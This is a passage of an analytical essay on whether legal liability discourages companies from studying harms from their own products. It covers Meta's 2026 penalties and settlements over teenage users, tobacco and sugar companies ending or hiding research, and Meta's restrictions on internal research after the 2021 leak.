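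The penalty and the fund total $942 million, about 40% of which was for misleading users. The judge also limited under-18s in the state to a combined 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (Gil, 2026). Meta told Gil that it would appeal and that it had been transparent about the difficulty of finding and removing harmful content.

Meta did publish some safety data in its regular enforcement reports, which estimate how common violations of its content rules are. The New Mexico court found that these reports were not enough to inform young users of the risks or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. The reports were hard to find on Meta's website and apps, and an expert testified that they measured Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how often users experienced them. User surveys like the ones Sattizahn ran on virtual reality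 come closer to measuring users' experiences.

### The settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta together in federal court in 2023. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), their case grew out of an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021, first in the *Wall Street Journal*. Those reports drew on research that Frances Haugen had leaked. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later, while the head of Instagram was still testifying.

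Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major social media companies agree to comparable protections for young users, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The minimum averages $1.21 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The judge approved the deal the same day, after raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

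Most of the terms of Meta's settlement require it to change its product. The California Attorney General's office describes them in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also hide like counts from these users, offer them a feed that does not use their personal data, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

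The California summary of the settlement lists no duty to study harms or publish the results, but two of the terms could still affect research. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general, but its job is to check that Meta complies with the settlement, which is narrower than finding out whether Meta's products cause harm. A court order will also forbid Meta to make misleading statements about its safety features. Meta could comply by checking its claims more carefully or by making fewer of them.

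The case ended before a verdict, so no jury decided how much the internal studies mattered. The states' public statements cite the research together with what Meta told its users. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful".

### Punished for studying, or for misleading people?

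The New Mexico penalty seems to punish Meta more for failing to disclose risks than for having studied them. The jury had to decide whether Meta had told young people enough about the risks, and a company could have run the same studies and published them without committing that offence. But the research also made the offence easier to prove. A company that says its app is safe without having checked can claim an honest mistake, at least until someone shows that it should have known better, but that claim is much harder to make when the company has a contrary study in its files.

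The two amounts in the New Mexico case give a rough idea of what Meta might have saved by never studying teenagers. It would have had a better chance of avoiding the $375 million penalty, though no guarantee, since the law also covers what a company should have known. The $567 million fund would probably have been about the same size. If Meta had instead published its findings and left the product alone, it would also have had a better defence against the penalty, but the judge could still have ordered it to pay for the harm. To avoid both payments, Meta would probably have had to change the features as well.

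A separate verdict against Meta in New Mexico shows that a company can face a large penalty for misleading people even when the case involves no research into harm. In October 2026, Meta received a $25 billion penalty after a jury found, in a case about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, that it had misled Facebook users about its privacy practices. Legal experts expect a court to reduce the penalty, according to *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026). The $42 billion in the title combines this penalty with the settlement with the states, so it greatly overstates what Meta has paid over harm to teenagers.

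Meta's research may have hurt it more by attracting lawsuits than by increasing the damages. The states began investigating after the leaked studies appeared in the press. According to a 2024 survey that the New Mexico court cites, more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) and TikTok (57%) every day than Instagram (50%). The state's own representative testified that Snapchat was the main platform criminals used to blackmail people with sexual images. If rivals escaped similar cases because they had produced fewer embarrassing documents, Meta was in effect penalized for doing research.

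Other factors could also explain the attention Meta received. New Mexico teachers testified that Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other platforms did, and the judge gave weight to its emphasis on personal relationships. YouTube also lost at trial, when a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against it and Meta on 25 March 2026, the day after the New Mexico verdict.

Olson expects records of internal testing and warnings to influence judges and juries in cases against AI companies too. Legal experts told him that Section 230 does not protect those companies, because their models create the content. Claimants could then sue over a chatbot's answers directly, alleging a defective product or negligence. Under strict liability, an AI developer would gain little in court from not having tested its model. It would gain more against a claim for punitive damages, because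 a test that revealed the danger before release could be the strongest evidence against it.

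## Why did tobacco and sugar companies end studies of their own products?

Cigarette makers feared their own research long before any jury saw it. They had millions of past customers, smokers were already suing them, and they publicly maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. A damaging laboratory result could increase what they owed for past injuries and show that their public statements were false.

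Outsiders can now read how the companies handled that risk because lawsuits opened their files. In a 1998 settlement with Minnesota, six leading companies agreed to make public millions of pages of internal records. A later settlement with other states required most of these companies to post their records online.

The federal government sued the tobacco industry in 1999 under a racketeering law. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. Over about fifty years, she wrote, different companies at different times "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents (quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*, 2009). They did this, she found, to maintain their public positions on smoking, protect themselves from lawsuits and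 avoid regulation.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler found Liggett, the smallest company, not liable. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the liability of every other defendant except two disbanded industry bodies, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. But a finding about different companies at different times doesn't explain why any particular laboratory closed.

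### The alleged agreement not to do biological research

In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, the research director of Philip Morris, urged his managers to start biological research, which meant testing smoke on living things instead of only analysing its chemistry. According to SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, he alluded in his memo to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" among the major US cigarette companies not to do such work in-house.

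Companies would have had a commercial reason to make such an agreement. A cigarette maker that found its brands less harmful than a rival's could advertise the result and set off the unravelling that Grossman described. That unravelling could not begin if nobody tested. The government hired Jeffrey Harris, an economist and physician, to judge whether the companies' conduct looked more like competition or collusion. *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D* covered Wakeham's memo as part of that analysis.

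Each company also had a reason to break the agreement, since it could learn from secret research what its rivals or critics might soon discover. Wakeham believed that other companies were already doing biological work, and that one had moved it to new premises "under conditions of extreme secrecy". So if the agreement existed, not every company kept to it. Wakeham's memo shows that a senior insider thought there was some kind of understanding, but it doesn't show who made it or on what terms.

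### R.J. Reynolds closes its animal laboratory

At a laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, R.J. Reynolds scientists exposed mice, rats and rabbits to cigarette smoke, partly to study emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs in the lungs. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a confidential memo of December 1969 whose writer had learned from a Reynolds scientist at an industry meeting that rats given the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes had developed emphysema. The researchers had also looked for other changes, apparently without finding any.

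Reynolds disbanded the project three months later, in March 1970. Joseph Bumgarner, one of the scientists, testified in a deposition that the company abruptly ordered him and 25 colleagues to surrender their notebooks to its legal department, then fired them (*Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results*, Los Angeles Times, 1996). He said lawyers and executives had ended the work because they feared that opponents would use the findings in court.

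Bumgarner had lost his job and was speaking 26 years later in a lawsuit against the industry. But other papers support his general point that Reynolds treated its research as potential evidence. In a 1969 memo, the research director, Murray Senkus, told the legal department that his staff would promptly remove reports from the files if the defence of "our present and future suits" required it. The Los Angeles Times' *1969 Reynolds Memo Urges Removing Files* (1998) reports that he also discussed declaring some findings "invalidated".

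Jurors in Minnesota saw that memo in April 1998, but nothing presented that day suggested that Reynolds had removed any reports, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*. A more damaging memo, described in the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*, cites a handwritten note by a Reynolds scientist named Rodgman, who said he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". According to the memo, company lawyers also opposed circulating a 1953 report on the evidence against smoking, and one told scientists to write "alleged" whenever they mentioned carcinogens. None of these papers is an order to close the animal laboratory, so the explanation for the closure depends mainly on Bumgarner's account.

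### Philip Morris moves its research to Germany

In 1969 Wakeham proposed that Philip Morris build its own biological laboratory. He wanted to expose several animal species to smoke and test for cancer, arguing that the company must know more about its products than anyone else. The chairman, Joseph Cullman, had "serious reservations", but he was willing to pay for contract research in Europe, which he considered "relatively lacking in risk and unattractive repercussions in this country".

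Wakeham later told Richard Kluger, who wrote a history of the cigarette business, that the company's in-house lawyer kept warning of a lawsuit that might ruin the industry. Wakeham said he "didn't altogether buy that view".

When a German laboratory called INBIFO came up for sale in 1970, Wakeham recommended it as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country", and Philip Morris bought it through a Swiss subsidiary. Philip Morris alone authorised the studies, but a Swedish professor paid by the subsidiary acted as go-between and passed on the results. In 1977, a researcher in Switzerland suggested sending samples straight to INBIFO. An executive reprimanded him, writing that the company had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact" with the laboratory, and proposed using a dummy postal address in Cologne instead. A handwritten note, which court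 documents attribute to the professor's contact at Philip Morris, contains instructions to send important letters to the contact's home, where he would act on them and destroy them.

In the early 1980s INBIFO exposed rats to either mainstream smoke, which smokers inhale, or sidestream smoke, which drifts from the burning end of the cigarette and makes up most of what bystanders breathe. The rats that breathed mainstream smoke recovered from each day's exposure by the next morning, but those that breathed sidestream smoke were still wheezing and had more damage to the lining of the nose. The researchers estimated that mainstream smoke would have to be two to four times as concentrated to have the same effect.

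INBIFO produced more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but its researchers apparently published no paper on the subject until 1994. Meanwhile, the industry denied that other people's smoke was dangerous.

The secrecy became less useful in 1990, when Philip Morris asked its outside lawyers whether INBIFO's files were immune from discovery and learned that they were not. Only 8 of the 53 papers the laboratory published between 1972 and 1989 mentioned tobacco, cigarettes, lung cancer or nicotine in their titles, compared with 48 of 76 between 1990 and 1998. The legal advice may have led the laboratory to publish more about tobacco. Yet much of what it published was useful to the industry, such as papers questioning the chemical markers that scientists use to measure exposure to smoke, and the published record still wasn't representative of what the laboratory had found.

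### Philip Morris closes its nicotine laboratory

Philip Morris also did some sensitive research in the United States. At its research centre in Richmond, Virginia, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied how nicotine affects behaviour. Their rats learned to press a lever for intravenous doses of nicotine. Scientists use this test to judge whether a drug may be addictive, because an animal that keeps working for a drug evidently finds it rewarding.

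DeNoble wrote a paper on the work in 1983, and Philip Morris forced him to withdraw it, according to the Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine*. The company closed the laboratory the following year. One of its lawyers also wrote to Mele, accusing him of breaking his confidentiality agreement.

DeNoble, who spent four years at the company, testified to Congress in April 1994 and later for the government in its racketeering case. He has said that managers shut the laboratory because its results would hurt Philip Morris in litigation. A surviving legal analysis by Shook, Hardy and Bacon, a law firm that defended cigarette makers, supports his account. The firm reviewed the two scientists' studies for Philip Morris and advised that doing and publishing nicotine research was unwise from a litigation standpoint (described in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use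 of Counsel Only. Privlog*).

In 1994 Philip Morris replied that it had not censored DeNoble's research in general and had let him publish some nicotine studies. It would not comment on the withdrawn paper. Henry Waxman, the congressman who released the paper, conceded that the company owned the research and probably had no legal duty to publish it.

The lawyers' advice makes this closure better documented than the one at Reynolds. It also shows how hard it is to separate fear of lawsuits from dislike of the results. Evidence that nicotine was addictive was unwelcome to a company selling it, partly because smokers who sued could use the evidence to rebut the company's defence that they had freely chosen to smoke.

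### Research that lawyers chose

The companies also paid for outside research through a joint body, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific advisory board normally reviewed grant applications, but industry lawyers selected the "special projects", often to obtain evidence or expert witnesses for court cases.

Kessler discussed these projects as joint research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, along with several special accounts that the lawyers controlled. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) had already alleged that lawyers recommended which projects to approve.

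According to notes from a 1981 meeting of the companies' lawyers, a proposal could become a council special project if the council's scientific director liked it. If he didn't, the lawyers could pay for it themselves. One lawyer said they had kept certain work under their own control because they were afraid of discovery.

Under this arrangement, the lawyers could avoid many unwelcome results by choosing questions and scientists likely to help the defence. In a 1970 memo to Cullman, Wakeham wrote that the company wanted "evidence which we believe denies the allegation that cigaret smoking causes disease". If a study went badly anyway, the lawyers could keep it out of print and claim that it was privileged. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes a passage in which Kessler wrote that lawyers told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake" and vetted their work.

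In 1985, while smokers' families were demanding internal papers, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson marked some existing biological and behavioural reports with an X and called them "deadwood". The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he had advised the head of research to clear them from his files.

### The companies' defence

The *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (Philip Morris USA, 2005) argued that the government had not met the racketeering law's specific requirements. Other defence filings described the council's contacts with scientists at the National Cancer Institute, the federal cancer research agency. British American Tobacco's filing described its own biological research, including experiments in which scientists painted the skin of mice or made animals inhale smoke. The companies also claimed free-speech protection, but the appeals court answered that the US Constitution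 does not protect deliberately false statements.

The defence partly answers the claim that cigarette makers refused to study their products. Reynolds, Philip Morris and British American Tobacco all ran animal experiments, and Philip Morris bought a laboratory for them. This record is a much weaker answer to Kessler's finding that companies suppressed and concealed results, because the research had to be done before its results could be concealed.

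### Sugar and Project 259

A sugar study that ended in the same year as the Reynolds project is harder to interpret. In the 1960s scientists disagreed about whether sucrose (table sugar) raised fats in the blood more than starch did. The Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, wanted to know whether gut bacteria could explain the difference that some animal studies had found. It hired W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham in England to compare ordinary rats with rats raised without bacteria. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs this work, known as Project 259, from internal industry documents.

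Pover's first notable result, by 1969, was that rats fed sugar had less of an inhibitor of the enzyme beta-glucuronidase in their urine than rats on a basic diet rich in starch. Other researchers had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. The result was only an indirect hint that sugar might cause cancer, because Pover had not measured tumours.

In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides, a type of blood fat, had fallen sharply in bacteria-free rats on a high-sugar diet. His next step could have turned this apparently favorable result for sugar into an unfavorable one. He planned to give the same rats normal gut bacteria and keep feeding them sugar. If their triglycerides then rose, he would have shown that bacteria help turn sugar into blood fat. He needed about 18 more weeks, roughly 12 more than his funding covered.

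On 10 September John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, told sugar executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation, by then renamed, did not pay for the extra weeks. Kearns and colleagues found no published results from the project.

They argue that the findings threatened the industry. Under a 1958 law, evidence that a food caused cancer in animals was grounds for removing it from the official list of foods generally recognised as safe. In October 1969 regulators had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, from the list after rats fed large amounts developed bladder tumours. Internal reports show that the foundation took Pover's results seriously and had no evident complaint about their quality.

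The Sugar Association (2017), an American trade group with ties to the foundation, replied that the findings had nothing to do with the decision. It said its archives showed that the project was late, over budget and affected by a reorganisation. It also said the British Nutrition Foundation was supposed to take over the funding but, for unknown reasons, did not. The association's statement does not reproduce the documents behind these claims.

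Kearns and colleagues themselves confirm the delay and the reorganisation. The original 15 months of funding should have lasted until September 1969, but by that June Pover was still waiting for equipment. Cost is a less convincing explanation for ending the study. The foundation had paid him $29,304 over 27 months, so at the same rate another 12 weeks would have cost about $3,000, or a tenth of what it had already spent.

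The timing also counts against part of the case for suppression. The foundation knew of the enzyme result by September 1969 but kept funding the study for another year, which would be surprising if the hint of cancer had alarmed it. The plan for another funder also weakens the case, because withdrawing money is unlikely to suppress a study that someone else will pay to finish. Kearns and colleagues, however, think the foundation knew that Pover had not secured other funding. They acknowledge that they don't know why the results were never published, and that Pover may have finished the work and found it unpublishable.

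### Lawsuits, unwelcome results or money?

Philip Morris's German laboratory gives the clearest evidence of motive, because the company kept paying for the research. It bought the laboratory, routed its samples through Switzerland, and commissioned hundreds more reports on sidestream smoke, so neither a shortage of money nor a simple dislike of bad results explains its conduct. Philip Morris wanted to know the answers without leaving records in the United States. Lawsuits were one reason, but the secrecy also kept the results from regulators, reporters and smokers.

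Unwelcome results and fear of lawsuits probably both contributed to ending the research at Reynolds and in the Richmond nicotine laboratory. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether each company would have continued if it could have guaranteed secrecy. The German laboratory suggests that Philip Morris might have, at least on some subjects. Nobody has comparable evidence for Reynolds.

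Project 259 does not firmly establish the foundation's motive. Hickson was rating each project's usefulness to the sugar industry, and he could have written "nil" because the results were awkward or because a late study of rat intestines seemed unimportant. Kearns and colleagues identify the dangers as regulation and lost sales, not lawsuits. The case is therefore weak evidence that fear of legal discovery stops research, even if the foundation did want to keep this study from being finished.

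In all these cases, the companies acted before anyone forced them to disclose the documents. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory 28 years before the Minnesota settlement, and Philip Morris closed its nicotine laboratory 14 years before it. They were responding to the chance of future disclosure, which their lawyers could estimate only roughly. The lawyers also had time to move research abroad, block the publication of papers and mark old reports for removal. Companies mostly lose these options once a study has leaked.

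## What happened to Meta's research after the 2021 leak?

By September 2021, Frances Haugen had already copied internal studies from Meta, then called Facebook, and the company could only change how it handled future research. Lawsuits have since made public some of the emails in which executives discussed how to handle it, and researchers who worked under the new rules have testified about those rules.

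### What the leaked studies measured

Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to lawmakers and reporters. The *Wall Street Journal* published its story about Instagram and teenage girls on 14 September 2021. It quoted an internal finding that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse (Digitpatrox, *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, copied from The Verge). Another story in the *Journal*'s series covered a 2018 change to the news feed that the company had justified partly by research on users' well-being (CJR, *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook*, 2021). Fortune (2021) wrote that the stories showed the company playing down its research on harms and failing to act because the remedies could slow its growth.

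The 32% figure concerns girls at moments when they already felt bad about their bodies. If only girls with such worries answered the question, and they made up half of the sample, the figure would amount to 16% of all the girls surveyed. It also relies on the girls' own view of what caused their feelings. A girl might blame Instagram for a mood that began at school, or not notice an effect the app did have. A survey like this can help a company decide what to investigate, but an experiment gives much better evidence of cause.

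### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta began Project Mercury, in which its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using its products. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), a Reuters report on a court filing by school districts suing Meta. This result covers only Facebook, so it is weak evidence about Instagram. A later version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), also mentions only Facebook.

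The school districts allege that Meta stopped work on the study and published nothing, after deciding internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another feared that keeping quiet about the findings would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

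Meta's objection has some merit. People know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better without it and so report that they do. Assigning people at random doesn't remove this bias, because only the people who quit can expect to benefit from quitting. But researchers can check for it, for example by asking people beforehand what they expect and seeing whether only those who expected to feel better report an improvement. Researchers would normally respond to a flaw like this by running a better second study.

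Meta ended Project Mercury before Haugen's leak, so the leak cannot explain that decision. If the school districts are right about the motive, Meta was already willing to abandon research with unwelcome results, which makes it harder to blame the leak for Meta's later decisions to refuse studies.

### Zuckerberg's email and the executives' options

On 15 September 2021, the day after the Instagram story, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, emailed Clegg and other senior executives. He wrote that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". New Mexico's attorney general obtained the email through discovery, and it became public in early 2026.

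Zuckerberg compared Meta with companies that he thought did less research. Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and its approach had "worked surprisingly well for them". He added that YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand" and that Twitter and Snap might not have the resources. He also complained that Meta was criticized more because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms than elsewhere.

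9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* points out that Apple is a poor comparison because it does not run a social network. Apple may therefore have had less to study. Zuckerberg's complaint about reporting is more convincing, since a company that searches harder for abuse will usually find more of it.

Accounts of the email differ on whether he considered ending the research or only reducing it. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that he asked whether Meta should stop researching mental health harms. In the passages The Verge quoted, he wrote that the company deserved praise for studying social problems, and he raised the possibility of doing less research but didn't order anyone to stop.

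At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, expected more leaks but thought trying to understand the problems was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the work to subjects where the company could already see "some clear degree of correlation" between a problem and the use of its products. Taken literally, his rule would exclude any harm that nobody had yet measured. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed with Olivan and added that internal research helped Meta make a good product.

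A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against abuse of its platforms, set out a range of options with arguments for and against each. Meta could centralise the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, which would give it more control over who saw their work. At the other extreme, it could disband those teams and hire outsiders when it needed a study. The executives recommended centralising, which kept the research available to the company while reducing the number of people who could leak it.

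Meta planned to announce the change shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the plan would leak and make him look as if he had been hiding something, and Meta announced the change before he testified.

### The public argument

In October 2021 Zuckerberg made a similar argument in public. According to *Mark Zuckerberg Addresses Controversy* (2021), he defended the company against Haugen's testimony in a Facebook post that he also sent to employees. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he wrote that attacking organisations that study their own effects teaches them that "it's safer not to look at all". He thought other companies had already drawn that conclusion, and he promised that his own would do more research and publish more of it.

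The argument was convenient for a company under attack, but Zuckerberg had written much the same thing privately to colleagues a few weeks earlier, so he probably believed it. The argument's weakness is that the leaked studies were embarrassing largely because the company had reportedly played them down and failed to act on them. Meta could have reduced such criticism by fixing more of the problems it found, although any leak would have led to some bad headlines.

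### The new rules and the researchers' testimony

Zuckerberg told investors on 25 October 2021 that the company had an "open culture" that encouraged research. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* quotes later internal guidance in which Meta told staff that it now had to weigh this openness against the dangers of "conducting and sharing research" about sensitive subjects and groups of people.

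Meta told the *Washington Post* that the changes were meant to make research accurate and ensure that product teams used the findings. Savage says research managers and her assigned lawyer told her the purpose was to protect researchers if their work leaked, and that lawyers also spoke of reducing risk to Meta. The document fits her account better, because it lists both conducting and sharing research as sources of risk.

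Savage and Jason Sattizahn described the effects of these rules at the Senate hearing in September 2025 and in written answers afterwards. Savage was the only researcher assigned to young people in Meta's virtual-reality division. When Meta was preparing to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, she asked to study children aged 10 to 12. Her lawyer took several months just to identify a way to do this, and the legal team never gave permission. The legal team also prevented her from doing original research into how children were being harmed in virtual reality, so she searched public app reviews for examples.

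Meta approved but never carried out another of her proposals, Project Horton, which would have studied how to establish users' ages. Meta says that research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage replies that the parental tools were already public when Meta approved the project, and that children can easily enter a false date.

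Sattizahn says the legal restrictions extended to what researchers could collect and how they could analyse it. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he says lawyers told him some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results, and that they also ruled out analyses that might make its products look harmful. A third researcher swore that he thought a lawyer was telling him to avoid data that could cause trouble with regulators. Meta says the lawyer was only keeping him to the approved purpose of his study, which did not include gathering information about children under 13.

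Both witnesses say lawyers also changed finished work. Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results in nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures. Savage says they removed details from reports or made them vaguer, and decided who could read the reports. Meta says its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to run.

Six current and former employees made sworn declarations and submitted thousands of pages of documents, so the allegations don't depend on two people's memories. Sattizahn worked at Meta before and after the leak, so he could compare the rules. Savage joined the virtual-reality division in January 2022 and saw only the later rules there. Their evidence is also thinner for Instagram, the subject of the best-known leaked studies, than for virtual reality.

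Stone said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, or about four a month up to the hearing. That figure is inconsistent with a complete halt to research, which neither witness alleged. Sattizahn says he and the other whistleblowers ran many of those studies under the restrictions they describe. Savage notes that an approved study may never take place, as happened with Project Horton. To show whether the leak reduced research, Meta would have to give the same count for the years before 2021 and the number of proposals it rejected in each period.

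### What Meta measured but did not report

Other documents show that Meta continued to measure serious risks to teenagers. A 2022 internal audit found that in a single day, Instagram's account recommendation feature had shown minors 1.4 million adult accounts suspected of inappropriate contact with children. In 2023 the company found that the same feature had recommended groomers to nearly two million minors in three months.

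These findings appear in lawsuit documents that Chapman and Steinberg examined in *Measuring Risk* (2026), a study from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy. They compared the documents with the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published in 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires very large platforms to make yearly assessments of the risks they create and to take effective measures against those risks. Both companies described many safety tools in their assessments but gave little evidence that the tools worked.

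| Safety tool | What the company told the EU | What internal data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's parental supervision | Parents can see and manage their children's use | 0.38% of young US users were enrolled in March 2025 |
| Instagram's "Not Interested" button | Users can influence what the platform recommends | 0.029% of users used it between November 2023 and April 2024 |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | Users can manage their time with a set of tools | About 1.5% of users adopted breaks between January 2024 and January 2025 |

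TikTok's daily time-limit reminder, which was on by default, reached between 77% and 91% of users over the same period as the breaks. According to lawsuit documents, TikTok's managers would accept screen-time tools reducing the time that minors and heavy users spent on the app by no more than 5%. For a teenager using it for four hours a day, that is 12 minutes.

The numbers in Meta's EU assessments often do not show whether a measure works. In the first quarter of 2025, for example, Facebook removed 4.6 million items under its rules against child sexual exploitation. Readers cannot judge that figure without an estimate of how much similar material Facebook missed.

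Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the released documents mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies had not yet been able to respond fully. Some of the data are old, and most cover American users, while the assessments concern Europe. The adoption rates in the table are harder to dismiss because they are recent, and nothing in them suggests that Europeans used the tools much more.

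The plaintiffs allege a similar gap in research that Meta chose to publish. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes their claim that company researchers found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%. The published study gave only the 3.1%, as an upper bound on problematic use. That figure is an upper bound only if the mild cases don't count as problematic, though Meta could reasonably argue that a category covering more than half of its users is too broad to mean much. Meta says the lawsuits oversimplify young people's mental health.

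In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user studies, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He said a famous leak had shown him that they would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". The 32% figure shows that this worry is reasonable, but publishing the full question, sample and method would partly address it and give outsiders less reason to rely on leaked fragments. Although he is only one witness, the analyst directly connected the leak with a preference for secrecy, and he objected to publishing the research rather than to doing it.

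### Which responses the record supports

The evidence is clearest on whether Meta shielded its research. Executives' emails describe a plan to control access to sensitive studies, and Meta itself announced the reorganisation. Limiting access makes leaks less likely, but it does not by itself protect a document from legal discovery.

There is strong evidence that Meta stopped studying harms in a few subjects, but only weak evidence that it did so across the company. The audits of 2022 and 2023 show that it still investigated some very damaging questions about teenagers. The refusals that Savage and Sattizahn describe often involved children under 13, whom Meta might have had to remove if it had known their ages. Sattizahn says that a research director, Tim Loving, told him that better age data would probably force the company to remove many accounts. Avoiding the data for that reason would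 be strategic ignorance, but Meta would have had the same motive without Haugen's leak.

Documents made public in October 2026 show that Meta also rejected internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. These rejections would strengthen the case against the leak only if they came after it. Meta's better-known decision to disband its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in its products, is weaker evidence. Meta made that cut in September 2022, and Fortune (2022) links it to cost-cutting as profits and the share price fell.

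The evidence that Meta softened research reports consists mainly of detailed sworn accounts, which Meta denies. Comparing drafts with final versions of the same studies could settle the dispute. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce more versions of one disputed slide deck, but not its lawyers' messages urging changes to it. Outsiders have seen few of the company's studies in any form. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, a newsletter founded by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, announces a catalogue of 31 studies that whistleblowers or lawsuits have made public.

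There is little sign that the leak led Meta to do better research. Its best example of openness is a project on the 2020 US election, for which outside academics designed studies with company researchers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the company had no power to restrict the findings. But Meta launched the project in 2020, a year before the leak, and gave it $20 million, as CJR reported when the first four studies appeared. Michael Wagner, who observed the work, judged the studies rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because it depended on Meta's consent. He explains why he does not consider it a model for future collaborations in an interview with Tech Policy Press, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Still, Meta did let outsiders publish work they had started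 before the leak.

The documents from October 2026 also describe Meta's goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt, an outside critic who links social media to worsening mental health. It is unclear whether anything came of this. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*, quotes two academics who have been drawn into the story. Candice Odgers says that Meta never approached her to shape her public comments, and Andrew Gelman says that it never contacted him about Haidt.

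### Did other platforms look away?

Documents from the same lawsuits suggest that some of Meta's rivals studied harms a good deal, although Zuckerberg believed they avoided criticism by studying less. TikTok classed more than six hours of use a day as "objective harmful usage", and one plaintiffs' expert found that ten million users, apparently American minors, exceeded that level. TikTok also knew that 19% of its users aged 13 to 15 were active between midnight and 5am.

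The Knight-Georgetown Institute's second comparison, *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), examines internal documents from Snap and YouTube and describes how both companies study users' behaviour and weigh safety against growth. It concludes that platforms have the technical ability to report risks credibly but lack the motivation and transparency. After juries found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Chapman said in the institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm* that both had "meticulously tracked" the risks. That contradicts Zuckerberg's remark about YouTube burying its head in the sand, although he may have meant that it published little research.

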